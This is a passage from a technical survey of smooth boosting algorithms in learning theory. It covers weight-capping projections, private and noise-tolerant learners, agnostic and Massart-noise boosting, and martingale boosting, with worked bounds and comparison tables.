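The update reduces the total weight to 2.82. Multiplying every weight by 3/2.82 ≈ 1.064 would restore the total to 3 but push example 1's weight above 1. The projection keeps example 1's weight at 1 and scales the other four by 2/1.82 ≈ 1.099, so that they add up to 2.

The hypothesis got examples 1 and 5 wrong, but only example 5 gains weight, rising from 0.067 to 0.073, because example 1 was already at the cap. If example 1 is mislabelled and every later hypothesis disagrees with its label, it will stay at a third of the weight for the rest of the run.

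#### Why the projection saves rounds

Suppose that after T rounds the majority vote is still wrong on some set E of κm examples. Let U be the measure that is 1 on E and 0 elsewhere. Its average is κ, so it is one of the measures onto which the booster may project. The proof follows the distance from U to the booster's current measure:

- **At the start**, every measure is κ, so the distance is κm · ln(1/κ).
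- **The update** reduces the total measure by γ for each unit of correctly classified measure. The weak learner classifies at least (½ + γ)κm units correctly, so this term lowers the distance by at least γ(½ + γ)κm.
- **Correct predictions on E** increase the distance, by at most γ(1 + γ) each. The majority vote is wrong on all of E, so an average hypothesis is right on at most half of it. The average increase is at most γ(1 + γ)κm/2.
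- **The projection** never increases the distance to U, by a theorem that Lev Bregman proved in 1967.

On average, then, the distance falls by at least γ²κm/2 per round. It cannot become negative, so

T ≤ 2 · ln(1/κ) / γ².

Running the booster for longer than this guarantees a training error below κ.

The factor κm cancels because the initial distance and the progress per round are both proportional to it. In SmoothBoost's analysis, the total budget is proportional to m but a round may use only κm of it, which gives the factor of 1/κ.

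For γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.05, the new bound is about 600 rounds. At κ = 0.001 it is about 1,400, compared with 211,000 for SmoothBoost. The new bound is always four times AdaBoost's.

With a stored sample, the booster can compute c exactly. For hard-core sets, the "sample" contains every possible input, which is too many to list. Barak and colleagues therefore estimate the total from random inputs and search for c, which lies between 1 and 1/(1 − γ). Allowing for the estimation error doubles the bound on the number of rounds.

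They also outline how a construction by Thomas Holenstein can combine the same hypotheses into a single hypothesis with error κ/2, without raising the cap. This error is nearly the best possible, because a booster with a cap of 1/(κm) cannot guarantee an error below (½ − γ)κ. That bound follows from the earlier argument about a weak learner that keeps returning the same hypothesis.

### A private and noise-tolerant halfspace learner

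A cap on the weights also limits how much a booster reveals about any one training example. An algorithm is *differentially private* if replacing a single example changes the probability of any set of outputs only slightly. *Efficient, Noise-Tolerant, and Private Learning via Boosting* (Bun, Carmosino and Sorrell, 2020) combines the projection method with Servedio's averaging learner to obtain a private halfspace learner that tolerates label noise.

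Their weak learner adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate of Servedio's weighted average to hide the effect of any one example. With inputs of length at most 1 and no weight above 1/(κm), that effect is on the order of 1/(κm), so a little noise is enough when the sample is large. With the paper's settings, the noise reduces the guaranteed advantage from ρ/4 to ρ/8, where ρ is the relative margin.

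The booster's weights could also leak information, because each projection makes every example's measure depend on all the others. If the booster projected after every update, the influence of one example could accumulate. Bun and colleagues avoid this with *LazyBregBoost*, which recomputes the measures in every round from the list of past hypotheses, applying all the multiplicative updates and then projecting once. Before the projection, an example's measure depends only on that example and the hypotheses. If the hypotheses stay the same, replacing one example therefore changes no other example's unprojected measure, and it shifts the projected distribution by only about 1/(κm).

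The lazy version needs 16 · ln(1/κ)/γ² rounds, eight times the bound for exact projection after every update. But it guarantees a margin above γ, about twice SmoothBoost's target, on all but a fraction κ of the examples.

For halfspaces, the paper sets κ to a quarter of the target error ε. At ε = ρ = 0.1, this gives about 378,000 rounds, compared with 130,000 in SmoothBoost's bound, because the constants are larger and the added noise weakens the hypotheses. At ε = 0.01, it gives fewer rounds than SmoothBoost's bound, about 614,000 compared with 1.3 million.

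The private learner tolerates random label noise at a rate proportional to ερ. Servedio proved a rate of the same order for malicious noise, so privacy does not reduce the order of the tolerated rate, but the private learner's guarantee covers only random label noise, which is milder. One of the two proofs uses privacy to show that the final vote works on new data, since an algorithm that barely depends on any one example cannot overfit much. Bun and colleagues say this proof does not seem to extend to fully malicious noise. An adversary who sees the whole clean sample can make many corrupted examples depend on a single clean one, so replacing that clean example changes many entries in the data.

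### What QuantumBoost changes

QuantumBoost, a 2025 algorithm by Abbas and colleagues, is designed to speed up the projection method. It still takes on the order of log(1/κ)/γ² rounds, but it reduces the work per round in three ways. A quantum computer estimates the scaling factor c, the booster projects only once every K rounds, and amplitude amplification replaces the accept-or-reject sampling of examples, which reduces the steps per sampled example from about 1/κ to about 1/√κ.

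If one run of the weak learner takes time W, the total running time is on the order of

W / (√κ · γ⁴),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The classical projection method takes W/(κγ²), plus terms that do not involve W. When the weak learner dominates the cost, the quantum version is therefore faster only if √κ is below γ². For γ = 0.1, that requires a training error below 0.01 percent. The analysis also assumes a memory that a quantum computer can read in superposition, which the paper acknowledges is very hard to build.

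Abbas and colleagues also call their strategy lazy, but it skips the projection in most rounds, whereas LazyBregBoost projects in every round. Skipping projections can reduce noise tolerance. If the multiplicative factor is 1 − γ, each round without a projection can shrink the average measure by that factor, which raises the cap accordingly. At γ = 0.1, ten such rounds could raise the highest weight, and with it the limit on the corrupted weight, to 2.9 times its usual value.

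### The smooth boosters compared

The table gives round counts up to constant factors. Its last column lists results proved specifically for each booster. The general argument that capped weights protect a noise-tolerant weak learner applies to every booster with a cap of 1/(κm).

| Booster | Highest weight | Rounds | Adaptive? | Noise tolerance proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | no cap | log(1/κ)/γ² | yes | none; random label noise can defeat it |
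| MadaBoost | 1/(κm) | 1/(κγ²), for the variant MB:½ | if advantages never increase | random classification, by correcting estimates; malicious, for halfspaces with a margin |
| SmoothBoost | 1/(κm) | 1/(κγ²) | no | malicious and nasty |
| AdaFlat | 1/(κm) | 1/(κ² · average γₜ²) | yes | agnostic learning |
| Gavinsky's tandem | 1/(κm), up to logarithmic factors | log(1/κ)/(average γₜ²) | yes | only the general argument |
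| GiniBoost | 1/(κm) | 1/(κγ²) | yes | only the general argument |
| Barak and colleagues | 1/(κm) | log(1/κ)/γ² | no | only the general argument |
| LazyBregBoost | 1/(κm) | log(1/κ)/γ² | no | random label noise, for private halfspace learning |
| QuantumBoost | higher between projections | log(1/κ)/γ² | no | only the general argument, with the higher cap |

The projection method is the natural choice for a user who knows a safe value of γ, since it has the same cap as SmoothBoost and a much better bound on the number of rounds for small κ. An adaptive booster may still finish sooner when the hypotheses vary a lot in quality.

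### The cost in training examples

Smoothness can also affect the number of examples that learning requires. If the weak learner needs m₀ examples and works only on smooth distributions, existing smooth boosters reach 99 percent accuracy with on the order of m₀/γ² examples, or m₀ examples in each of about 1/γ² rounds. In their 2024 paper on smooth boosting, Blanc and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better in general, even with unlimited computing time.

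If the weak learner works on *every* distribution, on the order of m₀/γ examples are enough for a learner with unlimited computing time, because the weak learner's guarantee limits the class's VC dimension d. Suppose the class can label d inputs in every possible way, the labels are chosen at random, and each input has equal probability. A weak learner that has seen m₀ of the labels can only guess the others, so its expected accuracy is at most ½ + m₀/(2d). An advantage of γ therefore requires d to be at most m₀/(2γ), and the number of examples needed with unlimited computing time is proportional to d. This distribution puts all its probability on d inputs, so it is not smooth in a much larger input space, and a weak learner for smooth distributions does not have to succeed on it.

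For m₀ = 1,000 and γ = 0.05, the two amounts are about 400,000 and 20,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Known efficient boosters for arbitrary distributions also need on the order of m₀/γ² examples, so this gap does not imply that switching from AdaBoost to a smooth booster multiplies the data requirement by 20. Whether an efficient booster for arbitrary distributions can reach m₀/γ is an open question. The extra examples are due to a weaker assumption about the weak learner, not to the cap itself.

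#### A class that is easy to learn weakly

The lower bound uses inputs made of k separate blocks, with k about 1/γ². Each block has its own unknown function, which returns +1 and −1 equally often, and the label is the majority vote of the k results. With 101 blocks of 10 bits, each function has 1,024 values, so the target contains about 103,000 unknown values.

Accurate learning requires a large share of those bits. A learner that knew half of the functions perfectly would still get about a quarter of the labels wrong. Each training example reveals only one bit, its label, so the number of examples must be proportional to the number of unknown bits. The formal proof uses the fact that any one hypothesis is accurate for only a tiny fraction of the possible targets, together with a count of the hypotheses a learner could output after seeing a given number of labels.

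Weak learning needs only about as many examples as one block has values, roughly 1,000 here. For each example, the learner records the label as its guess for each block value in that example. Each guess is slightly better than chance, because a single block agrees with the majority of 101 about 54 percent of the time. Under the uniform distribution, a majority vote over the guesses has an advantage on the order of 1/√k, which is about γ.

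On other smooth distributions, the errors in the guesses can be correlated. Suppose all the guesses are right on a third of the inputs, and just under half of them are right on the rest. The guesses are good on average, but their majority is correct only a third of the time. Blanc and colleagues solve this by replacing the majority with a randomly chosen threshold on the sum of the guesses. The output is then correct about half the time on inputs where the vote is nearly tied, and more often on inputs with large majorities. Smoothness makes very large sums rare, which keeps the range of thresholds small and the advantage close to 1/√k.

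In every known proof of Impagliazzo's theorem, the hard-core set is hard only for circuits about γ² times the size of the original ones, because the booster combines about 1/γ² circuits. Whether this loss is necessary was an old question, and Blanc and colleagues used the same block functions to show that, for some functions, no proof can avoid it. Kumar (2025), in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma*, has since given a simpler argument.

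## Smooth boosting when only the labels are wrong

When an adversary can change labels but not inputs, the learner can trust the inputs but doesn't know which labels are false. Boosting theory mostly treats this case as agnostic learning, in which the goal is an error of at most err\* + ε. Here err\* is the lowest error of any function in a given class, measured against the given labels.

Meeting this goal also bounds the error against the clean target. If the adversary flips the labels on a fraction η of the inputs, the target disagrees with the given labels on that fraction, so err\* is at most η. The learner's hypothesis then disagrees with the given labels on at most η + ε of the inputs, and with the clean labels on at most 2η + ε. No learner that outputs a deterministic hypothesis can guarantee an error below 2η on the clean labels.

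### What a weak learner can promise on arbitrary labels

The ordinary definition of a weak learner requires an error of at most ½ − γ under every weighting, which no algorithm can achieve on arbitrary labels. *Sample-Efficient Agnostic Boosting* (Ghai and Singh, 2024) points out that if every label is a fair coin flip, all classifiers have an error of ½ on new data. The definition therefore has to allow a larger error when even the best concept has a high error.

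The usual way to do this is through the *correlation* of a hypothesis with the labels, which is the average of y·h(x). For predictions of +1 or −1 it equals 1 − 2 · error, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1. In 2009, Kalai and Kanade, in *Potential-Based Agnostic Boosting*, defined an *agnostic weak learner* as one whose hypothesis h satisfies

cor(h) ≥ s · (highest correlation of any concept in the class) − ε₀.

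Here s is a fixed share between 0 and 1, and ε₀ is a small slack. Most papers call the share γ, but on clean labels it is about twice the advantage. Suppose s = 0.1 and ε₀ = 0.01. If the best concept has an error of 20 percent, its correlation is 0.6, so the weak learner must reach a correlation of 0.05, which is an error of 47.5 percent. If the best concept has an error of 45 percent, its correlation is 0.1, so the weak learner needs only a correlation of 0 and can guess at random.

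The slack is unavoidable because the learner sees a finite sample. Kalai and Kanade give the example of a class with two concepts, one with zero correlation and one with a tiny positive correlation. A learner with m examples can't tell them apart if the difference is much smaller than 1/√m.

### Smoothness and the best concept's mistakes

Gavinsky's 2003 analysis uses an older definition, in which the weak learner's error is at most err\* + β under every distribution, for a fixed β below ½. His argument treats the best concept's mistakes much as Servedio treats corrupted examples. They hold a share err\* of the original weight. If no example's weight exceeds 1/(κm), their share can grow to at most err\*/κ, so some concept in the class still has an error of at most err\*/κ. The weak learner's advantage is then at least

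½ − β − err\*/κ.

This stays positive as long as κ is above err\*/(½ − β). Because κ is also the training error at which the booster stops, Gavinsky obtains a final error of

err\*/(½ − β) + ζ,

where ζ can be as small as the user likes, at the cost of up to 1/(4ζ²(½ − β)²) rounds. With β = 0.25 and ζ = 0.01, that is 40,000 rounds. He also proved that no booster can improve on this error by more than a factor of about 2 under the same definition.

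The boosted error bound is a multiple of the best error, err\*, so boosting helps only when the labels are nearly clean. With β = 0.25, the multiple is 4. If the best error is 2 percent, the weak learner alone guarantees an error of at most 27 percent, and boosting lowers this to about 8 percent. If the best error is 15 percent, the weak learner guarantees 40 percent, but the boosted bound is 60 percent, which is worse than guessing. Boosting improves the guarantee only if err\* is below β(1 − 2β)/(1 + 2β), which is 8.3 percent here. The bound was still a large advance on the 2001 bound by Shai Ben-David, Philip Long and Yishay Mansour, which at β = 0.25 falls below 100 percent only when the best error is under about 5 in a million.

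### Boosting by relabelling

Kalai and Kanade's definition allows a booster to get within ε of the best error, rather than within ε of a multiple of it. Their algorithm uses MadaBoost's weights to randomise labels instead of reweighting examples, so the distribution of the inputs doesn't change.

The booster starts with the score H(x) = 0 for every input. Each round has five steps:

1. Draw fresh examples, and give each one the number w = min(1, exp(−yH(x))).
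2. Keep each label with probability w. Otherwise, replace it with the result of a fair coin flip.
3. Run the weak learner on the relabelled examples to get a hypothesis g.
4. On a separate sample, compute the average of w · y · g(x). Compute the same average for the *negated vote*, −sign(H), which reverses every current prediction.
5. Choose whichever of the two has the higher average a, and add a times that classifier to H.

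At the end, the booster outputs the sign of whichever H made the fewest mistakes on the separate sample.

#### One example relabelled

Suppose an example has the label +1 and w = 0.3. The booster keeps the label with probability 0.3 and otherwise replaces it with +1 or −1, chosen with equal probability. The weak learner therefore receives +1 with probability 0.65 and −1 with probability 0.35.

A hypothesis that predicts +1 on this input gains 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3 in expected correlation, and one that predicts −1 loses 0.3. Giving the original example a weight of 0.3 has the same effect, because it then contributes 0.3 · y · h(x). The coin flips cancel on average, so only the labels the booster deliberately kept affect a hypothesis's expected correlation.

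In a single run, though, the example contributes +1 or −1, never the average of 0.3, so random relabelling adds noise. In Kalai and Kanade's experiments, it performed much worse than a version that gives the weak learner both (x, +1) with weight 0.65 and (x, −1) with weight 0.35 instead of flipping a coin. Feldman splits examples in the same way in *Agnostic Boosting*.

With ordinary reweighting, a smooth booster divides its weights by their total, whereas relabelling leaves the downweighted examples in the data as noise. If the average weight w is 0.05 and a hypothesis has a correlation of 0.2 under the normalised weights, its correlation on the relabelled data is only 0.01, which takes on the order of 10,000 examples to detect.

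In return, the weak learner has to work for only one distribution of inputs. Kalai and Kanade use this to learn halfspaces when the inputs are uniform over length-n strings of +1s and −1s. Their weak learner finds the product of a limited number of coordinates that correlates best with the labels. That number grows like 1/ε⁴, and the running time is n raised to roughly that power.

#### Why the negated vote is there

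An example that the current vote gets wrong has w = 1, so it always keeps its label. Relabelling only randomises labels that the vote gets right. The vote loses all the correlation it had from those examples, and any other concept loses at most as much. Therefore, if the best concept had a higher correlation than the vote before relabelling, its lead is at least as large afterwards.

Suppose the best concept is ahead of the vote by more than ε₀/s + ε. Then either the best concept has a correlation of at least ε₀/s + ε/2 on the relabelled data, or the vote has a correlation below −ε/2. In the first case, the weak learner must return a hypothesis with a correlation of at least sε/2. In the second, the negated vote is a useful hypothesis, and adding it moves the vote's overconfident scores towards zero.

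Either way, MadaBoost's loss falls by an amount on the order of s²ε². The loss starts at 1 and cannot go below 0, so some vote's correlation must be within ε₀/s + ε of the best concept's after a number of rounds on the order of 1/(s²ε²).

This does not contradict Long and Servedio's theorem about convex potential boosters, although the loss is convex. On their four examples, with dataset parameter 0.03 and 10 percent noise, MadaBoost gets stuck at a vote where neither coordinate has any correlation with the weighted labels. But the *sign* of the first coordinate still has a correlation of 0.47 with the relabelled data, so an agnostic weak learner with s = 0.1 would have to return a hypothesis with a correlation of at least 0.047, minus the slack. A learner that can only return the two coordinates doesn't meet this requirement. The stuck vote also has a correlation of −0.34, so the booster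 could continue by adding its negation, which no linear vote over the coordinates can reproduce.

The changes made little difference on ordinary data. Kalai and Kanade ran AdaBoost, MadaBoost and the new booster (without coin flips) on eight UCI datasets, using one-split trees. Without added noise, the mean errors were 14.7, 15.1 and 15.2 percent. With 20 percent of labels flipped, they were 31.2, 30.4 and 30.5 percent. The noise seems to have affected the test labels too, in which case even a perfect classifier would have an error of about 20 percent.

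The main obstacle is finding an agnostic weak learner. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite evidence that this is computationally intractable under arbitrary input distributions, even for halfspaces or a single axis-aligned rectangle.

### Massart noise

Under Massart noise, each label flips with probability at most η < ½, so weak learning can be feasible where agnostic weak learning is not. A Massart weak learner with parameters α and γ must have an advantage of at least γ on any distribution in which each label flips with probability at most ½ − α.

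Capped weights alone do not keep the booster's distributions within that limit. Suppose an input has true label +1, its label flips with probability 0.2, and the current score is +2. Under MadaBoost's weights, a clean copy has weight exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 and a flipped copy has weight 1. The flipped copies hold 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.135), or 65 percent, of this input's weight. The false label now looks like the true one to the weak learner, whose guarantee no longer applies. This can happen even when all the flipped examples together hold only a small share of the total weight.

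The solution of Diakonikolas and colleagues is to withhold an input from the weak learner, whatever its label, once the vote is too confident about it. The cutoff is a score of absolute value

ln((1 − η)/(η + c)), where c = 4ηα/(1 − 2α).

With η = 0.2 and α = 0.05, the cutoff is 1.19. A clean copy of an input at the cutoff has weight 0.31, and the flipped copies hold 45 percent of that input's total weight, which is ½ − α, the most the weak learner can handle.

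Withholding only the confidently classified copies of an input would not work, because the weak learner would then see that input only with its label flipped.

The vote might also be wrong by a large margin on a withheld input, and the weak learner can no longer correct it. So in every round, the booster measures the vote's error on the withheld examples. If more than about an η + ε fraction of their labels disagree with the vote, the booster moves the withheld examples' scores slightly towards zero, much as Kalai and Kanade's negated vote does. Some of these examples then fall below the cutoff and return to the weak learner. The algorithm stops once the average weight falls to about η.

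The final error against the given labels is at most η + ε, for any ε above 8ηα/(1 − 2α). With η = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the bound is about 10.8 percent, or 12 percent against the clean target. The error approaches η as α approaches zero, that is, as the weak learner can handle flipping probabilities closer to ½. Boosting takes on the order of log²(1/η)/γ² rounds. Diakonikolas and colleagues used this result to give the first efficient algorithm for learning unions of a fixed number of rectangles under Massart noise.

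#### Why no black-box booster can do much better

An error of η can be far from the best possible. If 1 percent of inputs have labels that flip with probability 0.4 and all other labels are correct, the target disagrees with only 0.4 percent of labels. The booster's guaranteed error is still about 40 percent, because η is the highest flipping probability.

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that this gap is unavoidable for efficient black-box boosters if one-way functions exist. No such booster can guarantee an error noticeably below η, even when the target's own error is much smaller. (For random classification noise, where the two are equal, a similar limit was already known.)

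Their proof uses a target that gives most inputs the same label. A few of the inputs with that label are noisy, and no efficient algorithm can tell which ones. The booster then has two options:

- **Leave the balance of labels alone.** The weak learner can return the majority label for every input, which meets its guarantee and tells the booster nothing.
- **Shift weight towards the rarer label.** The booster can discard some examples with the common label or randomise their labels. Both methods also push the hidden noisy inputs towards a flipping probability above ½ − α, where the weak learner owes it nothing.

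The result does not cover algorithms that exploit the structure of a particular class.

### How many examples agnostic boosting needs

Recent work on agnostic boosting has focused mainly on sample size. Kalai and Kanade's booster runs for on the order of 1/(s²ε²) rounds and draws about as many fresh examples in each, so the total sample size grows as 1/(sε)⁴.

Ghai and Singh reduced this to the third power by reusing examples. The vote changes only slightly from one round to the next, so most of the previous round's relabelled data remain nearly right. Their algorithm mixes old examples with a few fresh ones, whose random labels also correct for the latest change in the vote. Each round needs only about 1/(sε) new examples. In tests on six UCI datasets at four noise levels, their booster was more accurate than two earlier agnostic boosters in 18 of 24 cases. Ghai and Singh also found a subtle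 error in the 2009 analysis of the choice between the weak hypothesis and the negated vote, and the error can be fixed by using extra samples.

da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting*, reached the second power, but with a running time exponential in the sample size. The current best result is by da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice (2026), in *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time*. It needs on the order of

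d/(s²ε²)

examples, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension of the weak learner's hypotheses. A lower bound of the same order shows that no agnostic booster can need substantially fewer in general. When err\* is close to zero, d/(s²ε) examples are enough.

The 2026 algorithm splits the data in half. It runs the weak learner on every possible small batch from the first half, then tries every vote over a limited number of the resulting hypotheses and keeps the vote with the fewest errors on the second half. Some batches contain only examples that the best concept classifies correctly. These batches are equivalent to clean data for the weak learner, so the hypotheses it produces include all those AdaBoost would need if it were trained on the correctly classified examples alone.

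The table ignores constants and logarithms. The last column uses d = 10, s = 0.1 and ε = 0.05.

| Booster | Labelled examples | Running time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Kanade | d/(s⁴ε⁴) | polynomial | 16 billion |
| Ghai and Singh | d/(s³ε³) | polynomial | 80 million |
| Ghai and Singh's 2025 follow-up | d/(s²ε²), plus unlabelled inputs | polynomial | 400,000 |
| da Cunha and colleagues, 2025 | d/(s²ε²) | exponential | 400,000 |
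| da Cunha and colleagues, 2026 | d/(s²ε²) | polynomial in the sample size only | 400,000 |

The 2026 paper gives the 2025 follow-up's number of unlabelled inputs as the third power of 1/(sε), while *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* gave it as the fourth power.

The last algorithm's running time is polynomial only for a fixed batch size, because the batch size appears in the exponent. With 10,000 examples and batches of 100, it would call the weak learner more than 10³⁶⁹ times. It is an open question whether any booster can combine the optimal sample size with a running time polynomial in every parameter. The slow algorithms have the advantage of working whenever s exceeds ε₀, while the efficient ones need a slack that shrinks with the target error.

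### When the adversary can also forge inputs

Some of these guarantees extend to data with forged inputs. Suppose a share η of the data comes from a fixed distribution that the adversary chooses. The clean target disagrees with the labels on at most a share η of the mixture, so an agnostic learner that works for *every* input distribution has an error of at most η + ε on the mixture. Even if all those errors fall on clean inputs, the error under the clean distribution is at most (η + ε)/(1 − η), close to the Kearns–Li limit. But this requires the kind of agnostic weak learner that seems computationally infeasible for halfspaces and rectangles.

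The feasible versions avoid that difficulty by making assumptions that fail when inputs are forged. The relabelling booster never changes the input distribution, so it can use a weak learner built for uniform inputs. If an adversary inserts inputs, the distribution changes, and the booster passes it on to a weak learner that has no guarantee on it.

The Massart noise condition is even easier to violate. Suppose one input has a probability of 0.1 percent, and an adversary who controls 1 percent of the data makes all of it copies of that input with the false label. About 91 percent of the labels on that input are then false. The flipping probability there is far above ½, so the Massart booster's guarantee no longer applies to any part of the data, although 99 percent of the examples are clean.

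## Martingale boosting: routing examples by predictions instead of labels

Capped weights limit the influence of a false label, but the weights still depend on the labels. Martingale boosting groups the training examples by the predictions they have received so far, whether or not those predictions were right. Long and Servedio first presented the method in a 2005 conference paper and gave the full version in *Martingale Boosting* (2008).

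### A grid of weak hypotheses

The booster builds a grid of nodes in T stages, starting with one node in layer 0, and layer t has t + 1 nodes. Each node above the last layer has its own weak hypothesis, which returns +1 or −1. An example enters at the top and moves down one layer at a time, to the right if the node's hypothesis predicts +1 and to the left if it predicts −1. Its position in a layer is therefore the number of +1 predictions it has received. After T layers, the final classifier returns +1 if at least half of the predictions were +1, and −1 otherwise.

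An example that receives +1 and then −1 reaches the same node as one that receives −1 and then +1. Because paths merge this way, the grid needs only T(T + 1)/2 hypotheses. In a tree without merging, the number of nodes would double with every layer.

To train a layer, the booster sends the examples through the finished layers above it and runs the weak learner separately on the examples that reach each node. This prevents the weak learner from returning the same hypothesis repeatedly. For instance, the first hypothesis predicted +1 for every example at the right-hand node of layer 1, so returning that hypothesis again would misclassify every negative example there.

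Freund's boost-by-majority can be described on the same grid, but it trains only one hypothesis per layer, on all the examples, with weights that depend on how many earlier predictions were correct. Martingale boosting trains t + 1 hypotheses in layer t, although each example still passes through only T hypotheses in total, one per layer.

### The error bound as a random walk

The simplest version assumes that each hypothesis has a *two-sided advantage* γ on the examples at its node. This means that it is right on at least a ½ + γ share of the positive examples and on at least a ½ + γ share of the negative ones. The final error is then at most

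exp(−γ²T/2).

To prove this, take a random positive example and let X_t be the number of +1 predictions it has received after t layers. At every node, at least a ½ + γ share of the positive examples move right, so X_t grows by at least ½ + γ per layer on average, wherever the example happens to be. Now subtract this minimum growth:

Y_t = X_t − t(½ + γ).

Y_t starts at zero, and its expected next value is never below its current value. A sequence with this property is a *sub-martingale*, hence the name of the method. Each layer changes Y_t by at most 1. For such a sequence, Azuma's inequality bounds the probability of a large fall:

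Pr[Y_T ≤ −λ] ≤ exp(−λ²/(2T)).

The vote can be wrong on a positive example only if X_T is below T/2, which means Y_T is below −γT. Setting λ = γT gives the bound. Negative examples drift to the left in the same way.

The proof uses only the average drift at each node, so successive predictions don't have to be independent. The weak learner guarantees this drift because it trains on exactly the examples that reach the node.

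For γ = 0.1 and an error of 1 percent, the bound requires about 920 layers and 425,000 hypotheses. Long and Servedio note that for small γ the constant in the exponent can be raised from ½ to nearly 2. A constant of 2 would reduce the grid to about 230 layers, which matches AdaBoost's bound on the number of rounds. In the worst case, the walk moves in the right direction with probability exactly 0.6 at every node, and calculating its error directly shows that only about 130 layers and fewer than 9,000 hypotheses are needed.

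### Balancing an ordinary weak learner

An ordinary weak learner may have no advantage on one of the two classes. If 80 percent of the examples at a node are positive, it can get an advantage of 0.3 by predicting +1 for all of them, but this would move every negative example in the wrong direction. Long and Servedio prevent this by balancing the data and the hypothesis.

First, the booster reweights the examples at the node so that positives and negatives each have half of the weight. A constant prediction then has no advantage. Next, it makes the two predicted values equally common. If the hypothesis returns its more common value with probability r under the balanced weights, the booster keeps each prediction of that value with probability 1/(2r) and otherwise reverses it.

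Suppose a hypothesis predicts +1 on 90 percent of the positive examples and 70 percent of the negative ones. Its accuracy on balanced data is 60 percent, so its advantage is 0.1, but it gets most negative examples wrong. It predicts +1 with probability r = 0.8, so the booster keeps a +1 with probability 0.625. The new hypothesis predicts +1 on 56.25 percent of the positives and 43.75 percent of the negatives, so its two-sided advantage is 0.0625.

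Balancing divides the advantage by 2r, and r is at most 1, so at least half of the advantage remains. With only half the advantage, the bound becomes exp(−γ²T/8), and the booster needs four times as many layers. For γ = 0.1 and 1 percent error, that is about 3,700 layers and 6.8 million hypotheses. For decision stumps, which compare a single feature with a threshold, Long and Servedio suggest adjusting the threshold until the two error rates are roughly equal.

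To balance the classes at a node, the booster needs enough examples of both, but when it draws fresh examples from D, one class may rarely reach the node. If the probability that an example of the rarer class reaches the node is below ε/(T(T + 1)), the booster *freezes* the node, meaning it stops training there and always predicts the other class. Together, the frozen nodes add at most ε/2 to the error.

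### Why random label noise does little harm

An example's path depends only on its input and the hypotheses at the nodes it reaches, so flipping its label doesn't change its path. Under random classification noise at rate η, the labels at every node are therefore also flipped uniformly at rate η. In AdaBoost, by contrast, the share of the weight on examples with flipped labels grows as the hypotheses improve.

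Within a node, the booster still uses the labels to train and balance. Balancing is harder, because the booster must equalise the *true* classes using only the noisy labels. *Boosting in the presence of noise* (Kalai and Servedio, 2005) solved this problem for an earlier booster, and martingale boosting uses that solution.

Suppose 1,000 examples reach a node, 300 of them are truly positive, and the noise rate η is 10 percent. The booster receives 340 positive labels and uses η to calculate that the true share of positives is (0.34 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.3. It then discards two thirds of the examples with negative labels and flips 17.6 percent of the positive labels. The table shows the expected counts.

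| | True positives labelled +1 | True positives labelled −1 | True negatives labelled +1 | True negatives labelled −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 270 | 30 | 70 | 630 |
| After discarding | 270 | 10 | 70 | 210 |
| After flipping | 222 | 58 | 58 | 222 |

Discarding examples makes the two classes equal, at 280 each, but leaves false labels on 25 percent of the negatives and 4 percent of the positives. The flips raise the noise on the positives and lower it on the negatives until both are 20.6 percent. The weak learner therefore receives balanced data with ordinary random noise, at a higher rate than before.

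If the rarer class makes up a share ρ of the node, the new noise rate is

η(1 − ρ) / (ρ + η − 2ρη).

This approaches ½ as ρ falls towards η, and at ½ the labels carry no information, so the booster must stop before the rarer class becomes that rare.

#### The freezing rules

The noise-tolerant version takes a parameter τ, the error that the user accepts on top of η, and runs for T = 8 ln(3/τ)/γ² layers. It handles each node as follows:

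1. If the node receives less than 2τ/(3T(T + 1)) of all examples, the booster freezes it with an arbitrary prediction.
2. Otherwise, if the rarer true class makes up less than η + τ/3 of the node, the booster freezes it and predicts the more common class.
3. In all other cases, it filters the examples as above, runs a weak learner that tolerates random label noise, and balances the resulting hypothesis.

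The first rule adds at most τ/3 to the error, because there are only T(T + 1)/2 nodes. The second adds at most η + τ/3, because no node it freezes has a higher error than that. Examples that reach the last layer add at most τ/3, by the random-walk argument. The total error against the clean target is therefore at most η + τ. For example, with 10 percent noise and τ = 0.05, the error is at most 15 percent.

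Long and Servedio could not prove the same guarantee for boost-by-majority. They also reported no experiments, so the evidence for martingale boosting is entirely theoretical. The theorem that every convex potential booster can fail under random noise does not apply to martingale boosting, because it does not set its votes by minimizing a potential. On the four examples in that theorem, the second rule freezes the first node and classifies everything correctly. Mansour and colleagues found that ModaBoost also succeeds on these examples when it builds branching programs.

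### Why black-box boosters stop at the noise rate

An error of η is disappointing for random noise, since a learner with unlimited time can get arbitrarily close to the clean target. Kalai and Servedio had reached the same error of η + τ with a different grid-like classifier, and they proved that no efficient black-box booster can do much better.

#### Splitting and merging

Their booster adapts an algorithm by Yishay Mansour and David McAllester that builds a *branching program*, a decision tree in which branches can merge again. The algorithm measures the uncertainty of a leaf by 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of positive examples in the leaf. This is 1 for an even mixture and 0 for a pure leaf. The algorithm repeatedly splits the leaf whose split most reduces the average uncertainty, using a weak hypothesis trained on balanced data. It then merges leaves with similar shares of positives,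 as long as the merges undo less than half of the reduction from the last split.

Splitting a leaf multiplies its uncertainty by at most 1 − 2γ². Without merging, the tree could need a number of leaves exponential in 1/γ². Merging limits the total number of splits and merges on clean data to about 1/γ⁴, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For γ = 0.1 and 1 percent error, the published constants give a bound of 56 million. To handle noise, Kalai and Servedio freeze every leaf in which the rarer class makes up less than a fraction η + τ/2.

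Martingale boosting has a more regular structure. It sets a leaf's prediction using the votes along the path to that leaf, instead of the labels of the examples that reach it. It makes progress through the drift of the examples, so its proof needs no measure of uncertainty.

#### The cryptographic argument

The lower bound starts from a target that is positive on slightly less than a fraction η of the inputs. Suppose η is 10 percent and the target is positive on 8 percent of the inputs. A weak learner can then predict −1 everywhere, which is 92 percent accurate but gives the booster no information about which inputs are positive.

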